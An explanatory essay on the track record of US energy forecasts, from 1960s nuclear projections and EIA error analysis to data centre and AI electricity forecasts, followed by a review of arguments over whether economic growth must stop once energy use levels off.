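In March 1962, President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency responsible for nuclear power, to study its future. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes the report that the AEC sent him that November. The AEC estimated that nuclear plants could generate up to two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, but warned that this was optimistic. According to Craig and colleagues, the AEC designed its forecast to sell nuclear plants. Its analysts extended the past growth of electricity use, assumed that nuclear power would take a rising share, and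 expected the cost of nuclear plants to fall.

In December 1963, a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a nuclear plant because it expected the plant to be cheaper than one burning fossil fuel. It was the first order for a nuclear plant without government support. Within four years, utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants with a total capacity of over 45 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts). They planned 30 plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, according to Resources, a magazine published by Resources for the Future (RFF). Meanwhile, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept raising its long-range projection of nuclear capacity.

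The engineer Chauncey Starr expected the share of the country's energy used to make electricity to keep growing by 2.6 percent a year, as it had for decades. That would have taken the share to about 50 percent in 2000, but it reached only 33 percent. The trend had to end because a share can't exceed 100 percent, a limit it would have reached around 2027 at that rate.

After the oil shocks, growth in electricity use fell to a few percent a year. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, demand would grow 6.2-fold at seven percent a year but only 2.2-fold at three percent. Forecasters were slow to adjust. As recently as 1977, they expected the country to have about 75 GW more generating capacity in the summer of 1982 than the 580 GW total it actually had.

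By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 nuclear reactors with a total capacity of 110 GW, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) estimates that utilities had spent about $10 billion on these reactors, nearly seven percent of their spending on power plant construction since 1972. In most of the cases that regulators had settled, electricity customers and taxpayers bore most of the cost.

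One of the worst failures was in Washington State, where a public power agency planned five reactors to meet the demand forecasters projected for the Pacific Northwest. It could not sell enough bonds to finish them all, and in 1982 it stopped work on two that were 25 and 17 percent complete. Power Magazine reports that the agency then defaulted on $2.2 billion of bonds.

Utilities cited lower demand forecasts in about half of the cancellations. They also cited trouble raising money (44 reactors), changing regulations (37) and cheaper alternatives (18), often giving several reasons for the same reactor. The EIA thought many of the cancelled plants would have saved the country money if utilities had finished them, mainly by replacing power from oil and gas. The $10 billion therefore doesn't measure the cost of the forecasting error alone.

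Nuclear power never came close to supplying two-thirds of the country's electricity. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, counted 110 licensed plants in 1988, which supplied about 20 percent of the country's electricity. The share was about the same in 2000.

Forecasts of nuclear capacity stayed high even after the first cancellations. Joskow notes that RFF's 1979 study accepted a government range of 256 to 396 GW for 2000. The EIA's figures imply that utilities had ordered only about 244 GW in total by the end of 1982, so finishing every reactor ordered would still have fallen short of that range. About 134 GW of those orders remained after the cancellations, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

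Analysts at the California Energy Commission correctly predicted that growth in the state's electricity use would slow. One of their reasons was that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley had an air conditioner by the late 1970s, so home cooling there could not add much more demand. Craig and colleagues report that electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. They add that the argument could have failed if people had built larger houses or cooled them more.

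### Accurate totals that hid large errors

The EIA has published projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982, and for the first two decades its totals were much closer to actual energy use. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) compared the editions from 1982 to 2002 with actual use. The average error was about two percent for projections up to nine years ahead and about four percent for those 10 to 13 years ahead. The longer projections tended to be slightly too low.

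O'Neill and Desai then split each projection of energy use into two factors that are multiplied together, economic output and energy intensity (the energy used per unit of output). When projecting ten or more years ahead, the EIA on average overestimated output by more than 15 percent and underestimated energy intensity by more than 15 percent.

The two errors nearly cancelled. If projected output is 15 percent too high and projected energy intensity is 15 percent too low, projected energy use is 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 times the actual total, an error of only two percent. A reader who checked only the total would think the model worked well.

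Correcting only one of the errors would have made the totals worse. With the right figure for output and the same error in energy intensity, the projection would have been 15 percent too low. O'Neill and Desai suggest several possible causes of the error in energy intensity but did not test them. The EIA may have overestimated energy prices or how quickly efficiency would improve, or underestimated how much more energy people use as they get richer. O'Neill and Desai found no clear improvement in the projections over the period.

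Errors in different parts of the economy can also cancel out. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* (Winebrake and Sakva, 2006) found that small errors in the EIA's totals hid much larger errors for homes, businesses, industry and transport.

RFF's 1979 forecast also contained errors that partly cancelled out. It was about 26 quads too high for everything except transport and 11 quads too low for transport, so the total was 15 quads too high. RFF expected the distance Americans drove to increase by 38 percent between 1976 and 2000, but it rose by about 150 percent. RFF also assumed that cars would average 27.5 miles per gallon by 2000, but they averaged 22. Part of the gap for transport comes from a difference in counting, because RFF's figure for 1976 was already more than three quads below the EIA's.

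### Projections since 2005

Since about 2005, the EIA's projections of total energy use have been too high, as its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows across successive editions. The EIA kept projecting growth, but actual use has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s despite a growing population.

The EIA gives several reasons. The economy grew more slowly than expected after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Covid pandemic reduced travel. The economy also shifted towards activities that need less energy. New laws and regulations made buildings, vehicles and appliances more efficient.

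The EIA's main projection, called the Reference case, could not include those later laws because it assumes current laws stay unchanged. The EIA says its projections show what could happen under stated assumptions, not what will happen. That is a fair defence of the model, but people who plan power stations and pipelines still need to know what will probably happen. If governments usually tighten efficiency rules, a projection that leaves out new rules will usually be too high.

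The EIA's projections of total energy use tended to be too low in the 1980s and 1990s and too high after 2005. Raising the later projections to correct for the earlier error would have made them worse.

Large errors also became more common. One test covers 17 quantities in the EIA's projections, including energy use, production and prices. It counts an error as extreme if it is among the highest or lowest 2.5 percent for that quantity in projections made a similar number of years ahead. For 15 of the 17, extreme errors were more frequent in 2005–2014 than in the previous decade. For ten of them, including total energy use, electricity sales and coal use, every extreme overestimate since 1985 occurred in 2005–2014. Simulations suggest this concentration is very unlikely to be due to chance.

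The financial crisis and the growth of shale gas explain many of these errors, but some large errors for natural gas came earlier, in 2005 and 2006. In the late 1990s, forecasters had expected gas to stay cheap for decades, and companies built gas-fired power stations on an unprecedented scale. Offshore wells and Canadian imports then supplied less than expected, and the price rose. After 2007, shale gas brought the price down again. Anyone who extended the recent trend in gas prices could have been wrong twice in about ten years.

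### Growth that forecasters missed

While the EIA overestimated total energy use, it underestimated several fast-growing sources of energy. From about 2008, companies became much better at extracting gas from shale by drilling longer horizontal wells and improving how they fractured the rock, which lowered costs and raised output. Gas production grew faster than the EIA had projected in almost all of its cases. In some years it exceeded even the case that assumes unusually plentiful oil and gas and faster technical progress.

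The same methods raised oil production starting in the early 2010s. The EIA had expected slower growth in production and continued dependence on imports, but the United States became a net exporter of petroleum.

Wind and solar power also grew faster than projected from the 2010s onwards. Their costs fell rapidly, each unit of capacity produced more electricity, and state rules required utilities to buy renewable power. The EIA had assumed that tax credits for wind and solar projects would expire on the dates set by law, but Congress repeatedly extended them. The assumption of unchanged laws therefore made the projections too low for renewable energy and too high for total energy use.

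Solar power and shale gas could grow quickly without raising total energy use because they partly replaced coal. Cheap gas displaced coal in power stations, and coal use fell faster than the EIA had projected. A forecaster who correctly expected total energy use to stay flat could still have been badly wrong about which fuels would supply it. Likewise, rapid growth in either source is not evidence that total energy use will grow rapidly.

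The California Energy Commission checked its forecasts back to 1988 and found that it had generally overestimated peak demand, usually by five percent or less. Many people had nevertheless said that it failed to foresee rising demand when the state had repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001. Craig and colleagues attribute the crisis instead to a combination of events that hardly anyone had expected. A dry winter reduced the hydroelectric power available from neighbouring states, many power stations were out of service at once, and poorly designed market rules made it possible for suppliers to manipulate prices.

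In their 1963 forecast, RFF's researchers assumed that energy use would grow steadily from 1960 to 2000. It grew faster than that in the 1960s, so the forecast for 1970 was too low. Growth then slowed sharply after the oil shocks, and the forecast was about right for 1980 but 34 percent too high for 2000. Hans Landsberg, the study's lead author, wrote two decades after the study that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating". A forecaster looking at the record in 1970 would have had reason to raise the assumed growth rate, just before actual growth fell well below it.

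## What happens when fast growth in computing's electricity use is extended?

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services. Their electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would match the whole world's present electricity use in 26 years, so the growth must eventually slow. It could still stay close to 17 percent a year until 2030. In 1999 and again in the 2010s, forecasters expected computing to use a large share of the electricity supply, and both times actual use was far lower than they predicted.

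The figures below are in terawatt-hours (TWh), the usual unit for a country's electricity use. One exajoule is about 278 TWh.

### The 1999 claim about the internet

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes magazine that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, or 8 percent of American electricity. They put the share at 13 percent with all other computers included. They thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade, and that much of this power would come from coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the emails and letters that followed.

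Huber and Mills built their estimate from individual devices. They assumed that a typical personal computer, with its printer and other accessories, drew 1,000 watts, and that its owner was online for 12 hours a week. They then added the equipment behind it, such as the servers that hold websites and the routers that direct traffic. They also wrote that web traffic was doubling every three months and that demand for computing was outrunning any gains in efficiency.

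The article contains no calculation showing how computing's share of electricity use would rise from 13 percent to half, and its other figures don't support that increase. Huber and Mills put growth in total electricity use at about 3 percent a year, or 34 percent over a decade. Even if computers had taken all of that increase, their share would have reached only 35 percent. To reach half, computing's electricity use would have had to grow by 18 percent a year while all other uses shrank by almost a quarter over the decade.

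The estimate of current use was also wrong. Mills had detailed it in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues reviewed that report item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999). The table shows their findings.

| Equipment | Mills's estimate | Corrected estimate |
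|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh |
| Other web servers | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh |
| Office computers | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh |
| Home computers | 31 TWh | 5.0 TWh |
| Routers | 24 TWh | 5.2 TWh |
| Manufacturing | 29 TWh | 6.0 TWh |
| Total | 295 TWh | 36 TWh |

Mills assumed that each mainframe used 250 kilowatts, half of it for cooling. Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew only 150 kilowatts before cooling. Koomey and colleagues started from the power of a current IBM mainframe, quadrupled it to allow for accessories, added 50 percent for cooling, and got 19 kilowatts. Mills estimated the number of web servers by counting websites, although one server can host dozens of sites. Measurements showed that a personal computer used about 40 watts and a typical monitor 90, so Koomey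 and colleagues allowed 200 watts for the two together instead of Mills's 1,000.

Mills defended the 1,000-watt figure by arguing that many people left their computers on for 50 hours a week or more, and that a machine drawing 200 to 300 watts for that long would use about as much electricity as one drawing 1,000 watts for 12 hours. Koomey and colleagues replied by citing surveys in which home internet use ranged from 2 to 12 hours a week. The computers' other hours were not internet use, which was what Mills had set out to measure.

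Koomey and colleagues thought it was a mistake to single out the internet, because people also use computers to write and do their accounts. *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the U.S.*, a later study by Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues, therefore counted all office and network equipment. For each type, it combined the number of machines with their power and hours of use. The total for the end of 1999 was 74 TWh, about 2 percent of American electricity. Adding telecommunications equipment and electronics manufacturing raised the share to 3 percent, less than a quarter of the 13 percent that Huber and Mills had claimed.

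The same method had worked reasonably well for forecasting. In 1995, the Berkeley group projected how much electricity commercial office equipment would use in 2000. According to the group's web page, *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, the later count came within 15 percent of the projection. The group attributed the difference to people leaving more machines on at night than it had expected.

Total electricity sales showed no sign of a boom either. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, quotes government figures showing that sales grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1 percent a year after that, just as internet use took off. He accepted that settling the matter would take several more years of national data. According to Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*, American data centres used about 70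 TWh in 2014. That was less than 2 percent of the country's electricity, and their consumption had hardly changed since the financial crisis.

### The forecasts of the 2010s

In the next decade, researchers made similar forecasts for the whole world. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, projected data centres' electricity use to 2030 from the growth of data traffic. Each year's use was the previous year's, multiplied by the growth in traffic and reduced by an assumed gain in efficiency:

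next year's use = this year's use × (1 + traffic growth) × (1 − efficiency gain)

In the forecasters' middle case, data centre traffic grows 76-fold between 2010 and 2030. Efficiency improves by 10 percent a year until 2021 and by 5 percent a year after that, which cuts the electricity needed for each unit of traffic to about a fifth. Electricity use therefore rises from 196 TWh to 196 × 76 × 0.2, or nearly 3,000 TWh. IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives the exact result as 2,967 TWh, or 7.5 percent of the world's electricity. The share ranged from 3 to 13 percent across the three cases. The forecasters called the highest case "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought cost would probably prevent it.

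The result depends heavily on the assumed gain in efficiency. If efficiency had improved by 20 percent a year throughout, the same 76-fold growth in traffic would need only about 170 TWh in 2030, less than in 2010.

Gains of about that size had been happening. In February 2020, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues published a new estimate in the journal Science, built up from data on the equipment that data centres had installed and how they ran it. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports their estimate that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of only 6 percent, while the amount of computing rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

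Several improvements offset that growth. Each server ran about five times as many jobs, so companies needed only 30 percent more servers. The servers also used about a quarter as much energy for the same work, and storage drives used about a tenth as much for the same amount of data. Data centres also used less energy for cooling and other overheads.

Computing grew by about 26 percent a year over those eight years, and the energy used per unit of computing fell by about 20 percent a year. Multiplying 1.26 by 0.80 gives 1.01, so total use grew by about one percent a year. When two fast trends nearly cancel like this, a modest error in either one produces a large error in the total. For example, if the energy per unit had fallen by 10 percent a year instead, data centres would have used about 540 TWh in 2018.

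In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton calls it a common error to project future energy use from past energy use per unit of data. For instance, the power that network equipment uses depends on the number and speed of its connections, so its energy use isn't proportional to the data it carries.

Andrae later lowered his forecasts, but Data Center Dynamics found that people still quoted the old ones out of context. TechCentral.ie's *Data waves* reported one of his forecasts, that data centres would use 4.5 percent of the world's electricity by 2025. The actual share was about 1.7 percent.

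It is less certain that use was nearly flat in the 2010s. *Data center energy and AI in 2025* describes a review of 258 estimates by Mytton and his colleagues, who found credible global models from only two research groups, Masanet's and the German institute Borderstep. An older version of *How much energy do data centers use?* gives estimates for 2020 of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Borderstep. If use rose from about 194 TWh in 2010 to 400 TWh in 2020, it grew by about 7.5 percent a year.

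Masanet and colleagues thought further efficiency gains could keep electricity use roughly flat through one more doubling of computing after 2018, if governments and companies continued to push for those gains. At the growth rate of the previous eight years, a doubling takes only three years.

### Why growth returned

*Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, by Fan, Wilson and colleagues, divides the recent past into two periods. From 2010 to 2017, efficiency gains offset nearly all the growth in computing. From 2020 to 2024, efficiency kept improving, probably more slowly, but demand for computing grew faster than efficiency. The paper quotes the IEA's finding that electricity use began to accelerate around 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the only cause. Electricity use may have accelerated partly because some of the earlier efficiency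 gains were hard to repeat. For example, a company can move its computers from an inefficient server room to a large modern data centre only once.

AI has since become the main source of growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent that year, about three times as fast as the total for all data centres.

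This happened even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. A simple text question now uses very little electricity. Using AI to answer every conventional internet search this way would take less than 4 TWh a year, under one percent of data centres' total. But people increasingly use AI to make videos, reason through long problems and carry out tasks autonomously, and these requests can each take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text question. The major AI providers also reported three times as many active users as a year earlier.

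Data centres still use only about 0.3 percent of the world's total energy supply (485 TWh). Razzouk (2026), in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings accounted for most of the growth in electricity use in 2025. In the United States, however, data centres accounted for half of the growth, according to the IEA.

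### Extending 17 percent a year

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). That is 59 times what data centres used. At 17 percent growth, they would reach it after

t = ln(28,600 / 485) / ln(1.17) = 26 years

The world's total energy supply of 600 EJ is equivalent to about 167,000 TWh, or 344 times data centres' present use. Data centres would reach that total after 37 years. After 93 years, they would need as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Total energy use growing at two percent a year would take 443 years to reach that level.

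The table compares this path with linear growth of 70 TWh a year, the amount that data centres added in 2025.

| Years after 2025 | 17% a year | 70 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,060 TWh | 840 TWh |
| 10 | 2,330 TWh | 1,190 TWh |
| 20 | 11,200 TWh | 1,890 TWh |
| 26 | 28,700 TWh | 2,310 TWh |
| 40 | 259,000 TWh | 3,290 TWh |

World electricity use would also grow, but this makes little difference. If it grew by 3 percent a year, as it did in 2025, data centres would need all the world's electricity after 32 years instead of 26, leaving none for lighting, heating or the factories that make computers.

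The yearly additions would become a problem much sooner than the totals. World electricity use grew by about 830 TWh in 2025. At 17 percent growth, data centres alone would be adding that much each year by about 2041. If everyone else's use kept growing at today's rate, power companies would then have to build new supply twice as fast as they do now.

### What will slow the growth, and when

Some limits on this growth already apply. A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that new power stations and transmission lines usually take longer. In the United States, some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas. They would need to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to keep it running when a generator fails or demand jumps. Orders for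 gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, so turbines are in short supply.

AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers can build more factories and power companies can build more lines, so these shortages will probably delay growth for a few years without stopping it.

Money may be a harder limit. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. At that rate, annual investment would exceed $6 trillion in 2030. The companies can no longer pay for all their data centres from their own funds, so growth depends on whether lenders and investors expect AI to earn enough. If they change their minds, construction could slow within a year or two, long before any physical limit matters.

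The effect of efficiency is the hardest to predict. Better chips and software reduce the electricity needed for each task, and in the 2010s that was enough to hold total electricity use nearly level. But they also make AI cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. For the past few years, AI use has grown faster than efficiency has improved, and it is unclear how long that will last.

If fast growth continued, the size of the electricity system would limit data centres within two or three decades. Their growth rate would have to fall towards that of total electricity use, because their share can't keep rising forever. Their electricity use might follow something like a logistic curve, but it's hard to tell from the data so far where it would level off.

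Fan and colleagues project that data centres will use between 1,800 and 5,000 TWh in 2050, which implies average growth of roughly 5 to 10 percent a year from 2025. If use grew 17 percent a year instead, it would reach about 24,600 TWh in 2050, about five times their highest figure.

### Are the projections for 2030 too high or too low?

Growth of 17 percent a year leads to an impossible total after 40 years, but not after five. By 2030 it would raise data centres' electricity use to about 1,060 TWh, less than 4 percent of the world's present use. To judge whether the growth will last that long, a forecaster has to look at efficiency, construction, power supplies and orders for chips.

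The IEA's central projection already includes some slowing. In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. A year later it raised the figure to 950 TWh, which implies growth of 14.4 percent a year from 2025.

People who think such projections are too high can point to the forecasts of 1999 and 2015. Fan and colleagues warn of a "hype cycle", in which forecasters treat a phase of rapid expansion as normal. They accept the IEA's method, which relies on server shipments, as reasonable for the short term but are wary of extending the results much further. Plans for new data centres are also a poor guide to electricity use, because developers will not build all of them, and the IEA notes that developers often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

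Fan and colleagues also cite a much lower projection, in which governments around the world adopt policies to make data centres more efficient, and their electricity use rises from 230 TWh in 2023 to between 250 and 370 TWh in 2030. By the IEA's count, data centres had already passed the top of that range by 2025. Part of the difference arises because the low projection started from a much smaller estimate of current use.

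There is also evidence that the central projection is too low. Data centres' electricity use grew faster in 2025 than the projection's average rate to 2030. The IEA expects use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, which means growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. Satellite images show that the capacity of the most advanced ones more than tripled in 18 months. In the IEA's high case, called Lift-Off, data centres use more than 1,250 TWh in 2030, which would require growth of about 21 percent a year.

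Another study cited by Fan and colleagues covers only AI. It estimates that AI used 100 TWh in 2025 and projects that it will use between 510 and 880 TWh in 2030. If all other computing stayed at its present level, data centres would then use between about 900 and 1,270 TWh, so the IEA's central figure is near the bottom of the range. For 2035, however, the study's four scenarios put AI's use anywhere from 190 to 1,370 TWh, and the lowest figure is far below any of the study's projections for 2030.

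Current shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections make the highest projections for 2030 less likely, and the IEA sees more room for electricity use to exceed expectations after 2030. The next year's data will do little to settle which projection is right. Data centres would use about 555 TWh in 2026 on the path to 950 TWh, and 586 TWh on the path to 1,250 TWh. This gap of 31 TWh is much smaller than the 200 TWh difference between the two most credible research groups' estimates for 2020. By 2028 the gap would be about 130 TWh.

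## If energy use must level off, must economic growth stop too?

Economic growth could continue after energy use levels off if people kept getting more value from each unit of energy, as they have for decades. But with flat energy use, two percent annual growth would require 7.2 times as much output per unit of energy after a century and 380 times as much after three centuries. Physics limits how much of that increase can come from better machines. The rest depends on what people will value, and physicists and economists disagree about how large that part can be.

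### How fast energy intensity is falling

Economic output, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), is the market value of the goods and services that people produce in a year. The growth rates below are real, meaning they exclude inflation. Output equals energy use divided by energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. For small percentages, output grows at roughly the growth rate of energy use plus the rate at which energy intensity falls. Murphy gives round figures for the world of two percent growth in energy use and a one percent fall in energy intensity, which add up to three percent economic growth.

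Decoupling means that economic output grows faster than energy use, or grows while energy use does not. The world as a whole has managed only the first, weaker kind. *Energy Efficiency*, from the World Bank energy programme ESMAP, puts economic growth at 3.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2023 and growth in energy demand at 1.4 percent. Some countries appear to have done better, but trade can exaggerate their progress. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the decoupling came from moving industry abroad.

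The world now uses about 30 percent less energy per unit of output than in 2000, an average fall of 1.4 percent a year, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). The IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025* (2025) gives an average fall of about 2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.3 percent since then. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) gives a preliminary estimate of 1.8 percent for 2025, up from about 1 percent in 2024. Energy use per unit of output fell by more than 3 percent in China and more than 4 percent in India.

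The table shows how much the economy could grow at each of these rates if energy use stayed flat.

| Yearly fall in energy intensity | Where the rate comes from | Output after 100 years | Output after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | Murphy's fit to data since about 1960 | 3.0 times | 28 times |
| 1.3% | Average since 2019 | 3.7 times | 51 times |
| 1.8% | Estimate for 2025 | 6.1 times | 230 times |
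| 1.96% | Needed for 2% growth | 7.2 times | 380 times |
| 2.0% | Average for 2010–2019 | 7.5 times | 430 times |
| 4.0% | International goal | 59 times | 210,000 times |

If energy use stayed flat and energy intensity (the energy used per unit of economic output) kept falling at its average pace since 2019, economic growth would slow to about 1.3 percent a year rather than stop. The pace of the 2010s would be just enough for two percent growth. But nobody has seen energy intensity fall by two percent a year for a century, and projecting that rate over 300 years is as risky as projecting continued growth in energy use.

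### Murphy's argument

Murphy first argued that economic growth must end in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), and he returned to the subject in the journal Nature Physics in 2022. His reasoning has six steps:

1. Energy use on Earth must stop growing, because the supply has a ceiling and waste heat would make the planet too hot.
2. Machines can become only so much more efficient.
3. Once efficiency stops improving, all further growth must come from activities that need hardly any energy or materials, such as counselling or trading art.
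4. If only those activities grow, then food, energy and manufactured goods become an ever smaller share of the economy, and people spend almost none of their income on them.
5. People cannot live without food and energy. When the supply of something essential can't grow, its price will not fall to almost nothing.
6. Physical goods therefore keep some minimum share of the economy, and growth stops when they reach it.

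The first step rests on physics, at least for energy used on Earth. So does the second, when it concerns a particular machine doing a particular task. For example, a car engine or a coal plant turns heat into motion, and it can convert at most a fraction (Tₕ − T_c)/Tₕ of that heat, where Tₕ is the absolute temperature of its hot part and T_c that of its surroundings. For a power plant running at 1,500 K, the limit is about 80 percent. Murphy puts the efficiency of real power plants at 30 to 40 percent and that of cars at 15 to 25 percent.

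Other machines have less room to improve. Many electric motors are already about 90 percent efficient, and the best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Large savings in a small sector also reduce total use only modestly. Replacing every furnace and water heater with an ideal heat pump could cut the energy used for heating by nine-tenths. But Murphy estimates that this heating takes only 10 percent of American energy, so total use would fall by 9 percent. He concludes that the whole economy might become about twice as efficient, though he accepts that others might put the factor at three or four.

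If he is right about the factor of two, efficiency could supply only a small part of the increase that two percent growth needs. Output per unit of energy would have to rise another 3.6-fold from other causes over the first century, and 190-fold over three centuries. A fourfold gain in efficiency instead of a twofold one would allow only 35 more years of growth.

Those other causes are changes in what people buy and how much they value it. Thermodynamics limits how much light a lamp gives per watt, but not how much people will pay for a film they watch by that light. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that energy and heat put an upper limit on the world economy even after carbon emissions reach net zero. But a limit on heat limits GDP only if GDP per unit of energy has a maximum, and thermodynamics does not set one in dollars.

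### Must food and energy keep a minimum share of the economy?

Murphy acknowledged in 2011 that his conclusion about the economy was "not as direct a result of physics" as his conclusion about energy. His claim about prices is the weakest part of his economic argument.

In Murphy's 2022 example, physical goods make up half of the economy when energy use levels off, and the economy keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year. The physical share falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Murphy finds it ludicrous that essential goods would become almost free just when their supply could no longer grow. He argues that one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He also thinks that if food shrank to one percent of the economy, farmers would earn far less than everyone else.

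The economist Noah Smith replied on his blog, Noahpinion, that air is essential, limited in quantity and free. Anyone who tried to buy it all would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money reselling it. Smith's point about cornering a market is good and applies equally to energy. But air is free because there is far more of it than people need. Murphy is describing energy that has become scarce, so the example shows only that being essential isn't enough to make something expensive.

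Whether farmers would earn too little if food became a small part of the economy depends on how many farmers there are. If one percent of workers grew all the food and food made up one percent of the economy, farmers could earn about as much as other workers.

Even if physical goods keep a minimum share of the economy, growth could continue for a long time before they reach it. Murphy illustrates the limit with a minimum of 25 percent, which he calls arbitrary. If their share starts at 50 percent, the economy could then only double, which takes 30 years at 2.3 percent growth. With a minimum of 1 percent, it could grow 50-fold over about 170 years, and with a minimum of 0.1 percent, 500-fold over about 270 years.

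A more serious problem is that growth does not require the physical share to shrink. Suppose that the energy supply is fixed, the economy doubles, and people still spend the same share of their income on energy. Each unit of energy then costs twice as much, after inflation. Murphy would expect something scarce to become more expensive, but in this example the economy grows anyway.

The same is true of physical goods in general. Real economic growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity and quality of each kind of product, weighted by how much people spend on it. If physical goods keep a quarter of all spending and do not grow, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year, the economy grows by 2.25 percent a year. Growth can therefore continue even with Murphy's minimum share, provided that everything else can keep improving.

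Growth could still end because energy became too expensive. Whether it does depends on how easily people can replace energy with things such as labour, equipment or better designs. If they can replace it easily enough, energy's share of spending stays constant or falls, and output can keep rising. If they can't, energy's share keeps rising, and output approaches a maximum set by the energy supply.

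In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), Abbot, a geophysicist, and Malani, a professor of law and economics, built models to find out which assumptions matter. They first used a simple accounting identity to calculate that past improvements in productivity could support economic and population growth totaling 1.2 percent a year. They then used the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard model in which each resource keeps a constant share of spending, and assumed that a larger population produces more innovation.

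Under different plausible model settings, waste heat either never limited economic growth or did so within a few hundred years. Slower population growth could greatly delay the limit, but so could faster population growth, because more people would produce more innovations. Using a more flexible model and data on past resource use, Abbot and Malani found that people have been able to switch away from resources in short supply. They conclude that economic growth might continue for thousands of years, but stress how uncertain this is. Past resource use may also be a poor guide, because total energy use was still growing then.

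### Growth in value

Smith agrees with Murphy that growth cannot continue forever, but denies that economists think it can. In economic models, he writes, a "long-term" trend is only one that outlasts the cycle of booms and recessions, so it lasts more than a decade or two. The models do not depend on growth continuing for 400 years. This is a fair defence of the models, but it does not answer Murphy's claim that economic growth might stop within a century after energy use levels off. He thinks energy use could level off within decades.

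Part of the dispute is over what counts as growth. Murphy accepts that people could keep learning, inventing and improving their lives with a constant supply of energy. He calls this development, but Smith points out that economists would call it growth. A better medicine or a better film can add to GDP without using more energy than the one it replaces.

Virtual reality is the most extreme example. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2009 that "economics is about value, not matter" and asked why growth of one percent, or even ten percent, could not continue forever inside simulations. Murphy objected that some people would refuse to live in a virtual world. Smith replies that even if 100 people stayed outside, the economy would still grow if everyone else's virtual lives kept improving.

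A stronger objection is that simulations run on computers, which need materials and energy. Murphy makes this point in UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, using the electricity used in bitcoin mining as his example. A fixed supply of energy would limit computing, and so the number of simulated worlds people could run. The worlds might still improve, and growth would then depend on how much better each one could get.

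Smith instead expects growth to end when people are satisfied with what they have, perhaps because technology will let them change their own desires. Growth would then stop without reaching any physical limit.

### Karnofsky's calculation about atoms

Over thousands of years, even a small growth rate leads to totals that are hard to imagine as value of any kind. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), calculated what two percent economic growth would mean over 8,200 years. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The economy would grow to

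1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. The Galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

His estimate of the number of atoms is generous, because he uses a high figure for the Galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. He also counts the whole Galaxy, although nobody could travel more than 8,200 light-years in that time. As with the energy ceilings, a more realistic limit would change the date much less than a different growth rate would. With a thousandth as many atoms, the economy would reach the same ratio to the number of atoms about 350 years earlier, whereas at three percent growth it would reach 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size about 2,700 years earlier.

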